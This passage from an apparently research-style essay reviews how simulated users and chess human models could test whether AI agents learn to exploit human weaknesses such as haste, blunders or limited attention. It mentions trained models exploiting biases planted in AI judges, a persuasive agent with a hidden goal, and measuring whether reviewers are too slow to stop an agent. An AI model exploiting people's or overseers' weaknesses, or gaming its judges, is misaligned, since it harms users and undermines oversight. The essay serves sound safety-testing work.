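In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the whole range of behaviour in real and simulated users. They took real conversations in which people asked an AI system for help with coding or writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. They then measured how differently real and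 simulated users were spread across the groups. On a scale where zero means no difference, the best simulator scored 0.246 for coding, while two sets of real users compared with each other scored 0.028.

The researchers also found that in the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, rarely reproduced users who were terse or gave orders, and added enthusiasm, thanks and greetings that real users seldom offered. If terse users are often in a hurry, a test with this simulator would leave out many of the people most vulnerable to strategies that exploit haste.

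Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how such faults affect an assistant's training. They trained copies of the same small language model with different simulated users, while other language models judged the conversations. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. The other was the same model, trained further on messages that real users had written to chatbots.

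Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's average score with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred its replies to the untrained assistant's only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the other simulated user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Larger simulators produced significantly better assistants only when the simulators had been trained on real messages.

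These results are the strongest reason to doubt the proposed test. A 20-point gain with a simulated person may bring no measurable gain with real people. Suh and colleagues wanted to train more helpful assistants, but an agent that learns to exploit a simulated person faces the same problem. Its strategy will fail on real people if it relies on habits they don't have.

### Blunders and thinking time in chess

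Models of human players should be most accurate in chess, where researchers have millions of recorded games and can check every move with an engine. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a network on 117 million rapid games from Lichess, most of which gave each player ten minutes. The network receives the position, the players' ratings, the last 20 moves and the time remaining. Its first choice matched the player's move 55.2% of the time. The earlier moves contributed 5.2 percentage points to this accuracy, and the clock and time control contributed another 2.4.

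Kumar S reports that Otter systematically predicts too few blunders. Blunders are rare, so they have little influence on training, and the network tends to predict the most common move at each rating. A player's blunder is often a move that few others would choose.

An agent looking for exploits depends on these rare moves. The trap from the earlier example is worth *q* − 0.1 if the opponent overlooks it with probability *q*. Suppose 30% of people overlook it and the other 70% find the same correct reply. A simulated opponent that always plays the most common move never overlooks the trap. It matches people's choices 70% of the time, which would be excellent accuracy, but an agent that trains against it learns that the trap always loses 0.1, even though it gains 0.2 on average against people.

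The tester can partly solve this by having the simulated opponent choose moves at random according to their predicted probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the opponent will overlook the trap 30% of the time. But if the blunder's predicted probability is only 5%, the trap still appears to lose 0.05 and the agent still drops it.

A model that imitates people can match their average blunder rate. The human model that Dziwniel and Lu built blundered almost as often as real players when little time remained. But to reveal a trap, a simulated opponent also has to blunder in the same positions as people, which a correct average doesn't guarantee. Testers should therefore check a human model's predictions in positions where many people went wrong, instead of relying on its accuracy over all moves.

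Thinking time is easier to imitate. Allie, the chess program in *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search*, predicts how long people will think about a move. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.697 with actual thinking times, so they account for about half of the variation. A simulated opponent that used these predictions would run short of time after a series of difficult positions, and an agent trained against it could learn to create such positions.

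Allie tends to predict that people will move faster than they do. It was trained on blitz games, where most moves take less than five seconds, and its designers think this leads it to default to short predictions. A test with Allie would therefore probably underestimate how long a person spends on a difficult move.

Both projects also leave out some of the moments when people are under the most pressure. Kumar S excluded the fastest games from Otter's training because extreme time pressure changes how people choose moves. Allie's designers excluded moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock from their accuracy test to keep random moves from affecting the results. These choices make sense for a program meant to predict typical play, but an agent that exploits haste would look for those moments.

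### Exploits that work only on the simulator

A simulated person may have weaknesses that real people lack. The test then produces false alarms, which are strategies that beat the simulator but fail against people. The final step of the test catches these, but it requires some human trials.

Testers can reduce the number of human trials by first trying each strategy on simulators that the agent has not trained with. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants this way. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 88.5 with that model but only 72.9 with the simulator based on real users' messages. The assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5 with it.

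This check is useful but not sufficient, because a strategy that works on two simulators may still depend on something they share. With the simulator based on real messages, the untrained assistant scored 60.9, and the assistant trained with the role-playing model still scored 12 points higher. People noticed no improvement, although they compared replies on a narrower set of tasks.

### Exploits that the simulator cannot reveal

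People may also have weaknesses that the simulator lacks. These are a more serious problem for the test, because an agent can't discover a weakness that the simulator doesn't have. The human trials can't reveal these weaknesses either, since they cover only the strategies found with the simulator. If six of twelve suspected strategies work on people, the developers know that the other six were false alarms, but not how many strategies the test missed.

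Researchers can roughly estimate how many of these strategies a test would find by trying known ones on the simulated human, such as chess traps or the order of shapes that caused extra errors in the key-pressing task of Dezfouli and colleagues. If eight out of ten work, the simulated human probably lacks about a fifth of the weaknesses of that kind. Training can also fail to exploit weaknesses that the simulated human does have. In the experiment with eight biases planted in AI judges, the trained models exploited only six. If both rates applied, the test would find 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the strategies. The true share could well be lower, because known strategies may be the easiest to find.

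Combining different simulators can fill some of the gaps. Mehri and colleagues randomly chose between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, and the difference from real users was 0.226, compared with 0.246 for Gemini alone. Pairing simulators that behaved alike did not help. If one simulated user is never terse and another is terse in 10% of conversations, an equal random mixture of the two is terse in 5%, which is often enough for an agent to learn to deal with terse users. Mixing also reduces the frequency of unrealistic behaviour that only one of the simulators produces.

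Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes both easy and hard ones. To find human weaknesses that no simulator reproduces, developers would also need to let a copy of the agent learn from people's reactions in a small, supervised trial. Such a trial would be slow, and participants would have to know that the agent might try to mislead them, which could make them more careful than usual.

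A test that finds nothing shows only that a particular agent, after a certain amount of training, found no way to exploit a particular simulated party. Defending against the strategies that a test does find also offers limited reassurance. In Go, each defence stopped the known attack but failed against a newly trained adversary.

### Has anyone run such a test?

No published study appears to have given an opponent or overseer an explicit delay, attention limit or memory limit to find out what an agent would learn to exploit. Designers of game agents added delays and camera views to make matches fairer. Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries to exploit a model of human choice, but that model learned people's weaknesses from data, so nobody could switch off one limit and measure its effect.

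More recent work covers other parts of the test. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tested a persuasive agent with a hidden goal on both simulated targets and real people, but set no limits on either. A second language model that privately advised the target significantly reduced the agent's success. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead used simulated users to expose weaknesses in agents.

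*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes a simpler measurement for people who supervise agents. Testers would record the shortest time an agent would need to cause harm, and compare it with the time it takes to raise an alert, get a reviewer's decision and stop the agent under a realistic workload. They could also hide forbidden requests among ordinary ones and record how often and how quickly reviewers reject them. These tests would show whether reviewers are too slow or too busy to stop an agent, but not whether the agent would learn to exploit this.

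Testers may soon find it easier to build a suitable constrained party. *COGENT* (2026) describes a simulated computer user whose perception, memory and current state are separate parts that a researcher can inspect and edit. A tester could shorten the simulated user's memory without changing anything else, then restore the memory to create the unconstrained party.
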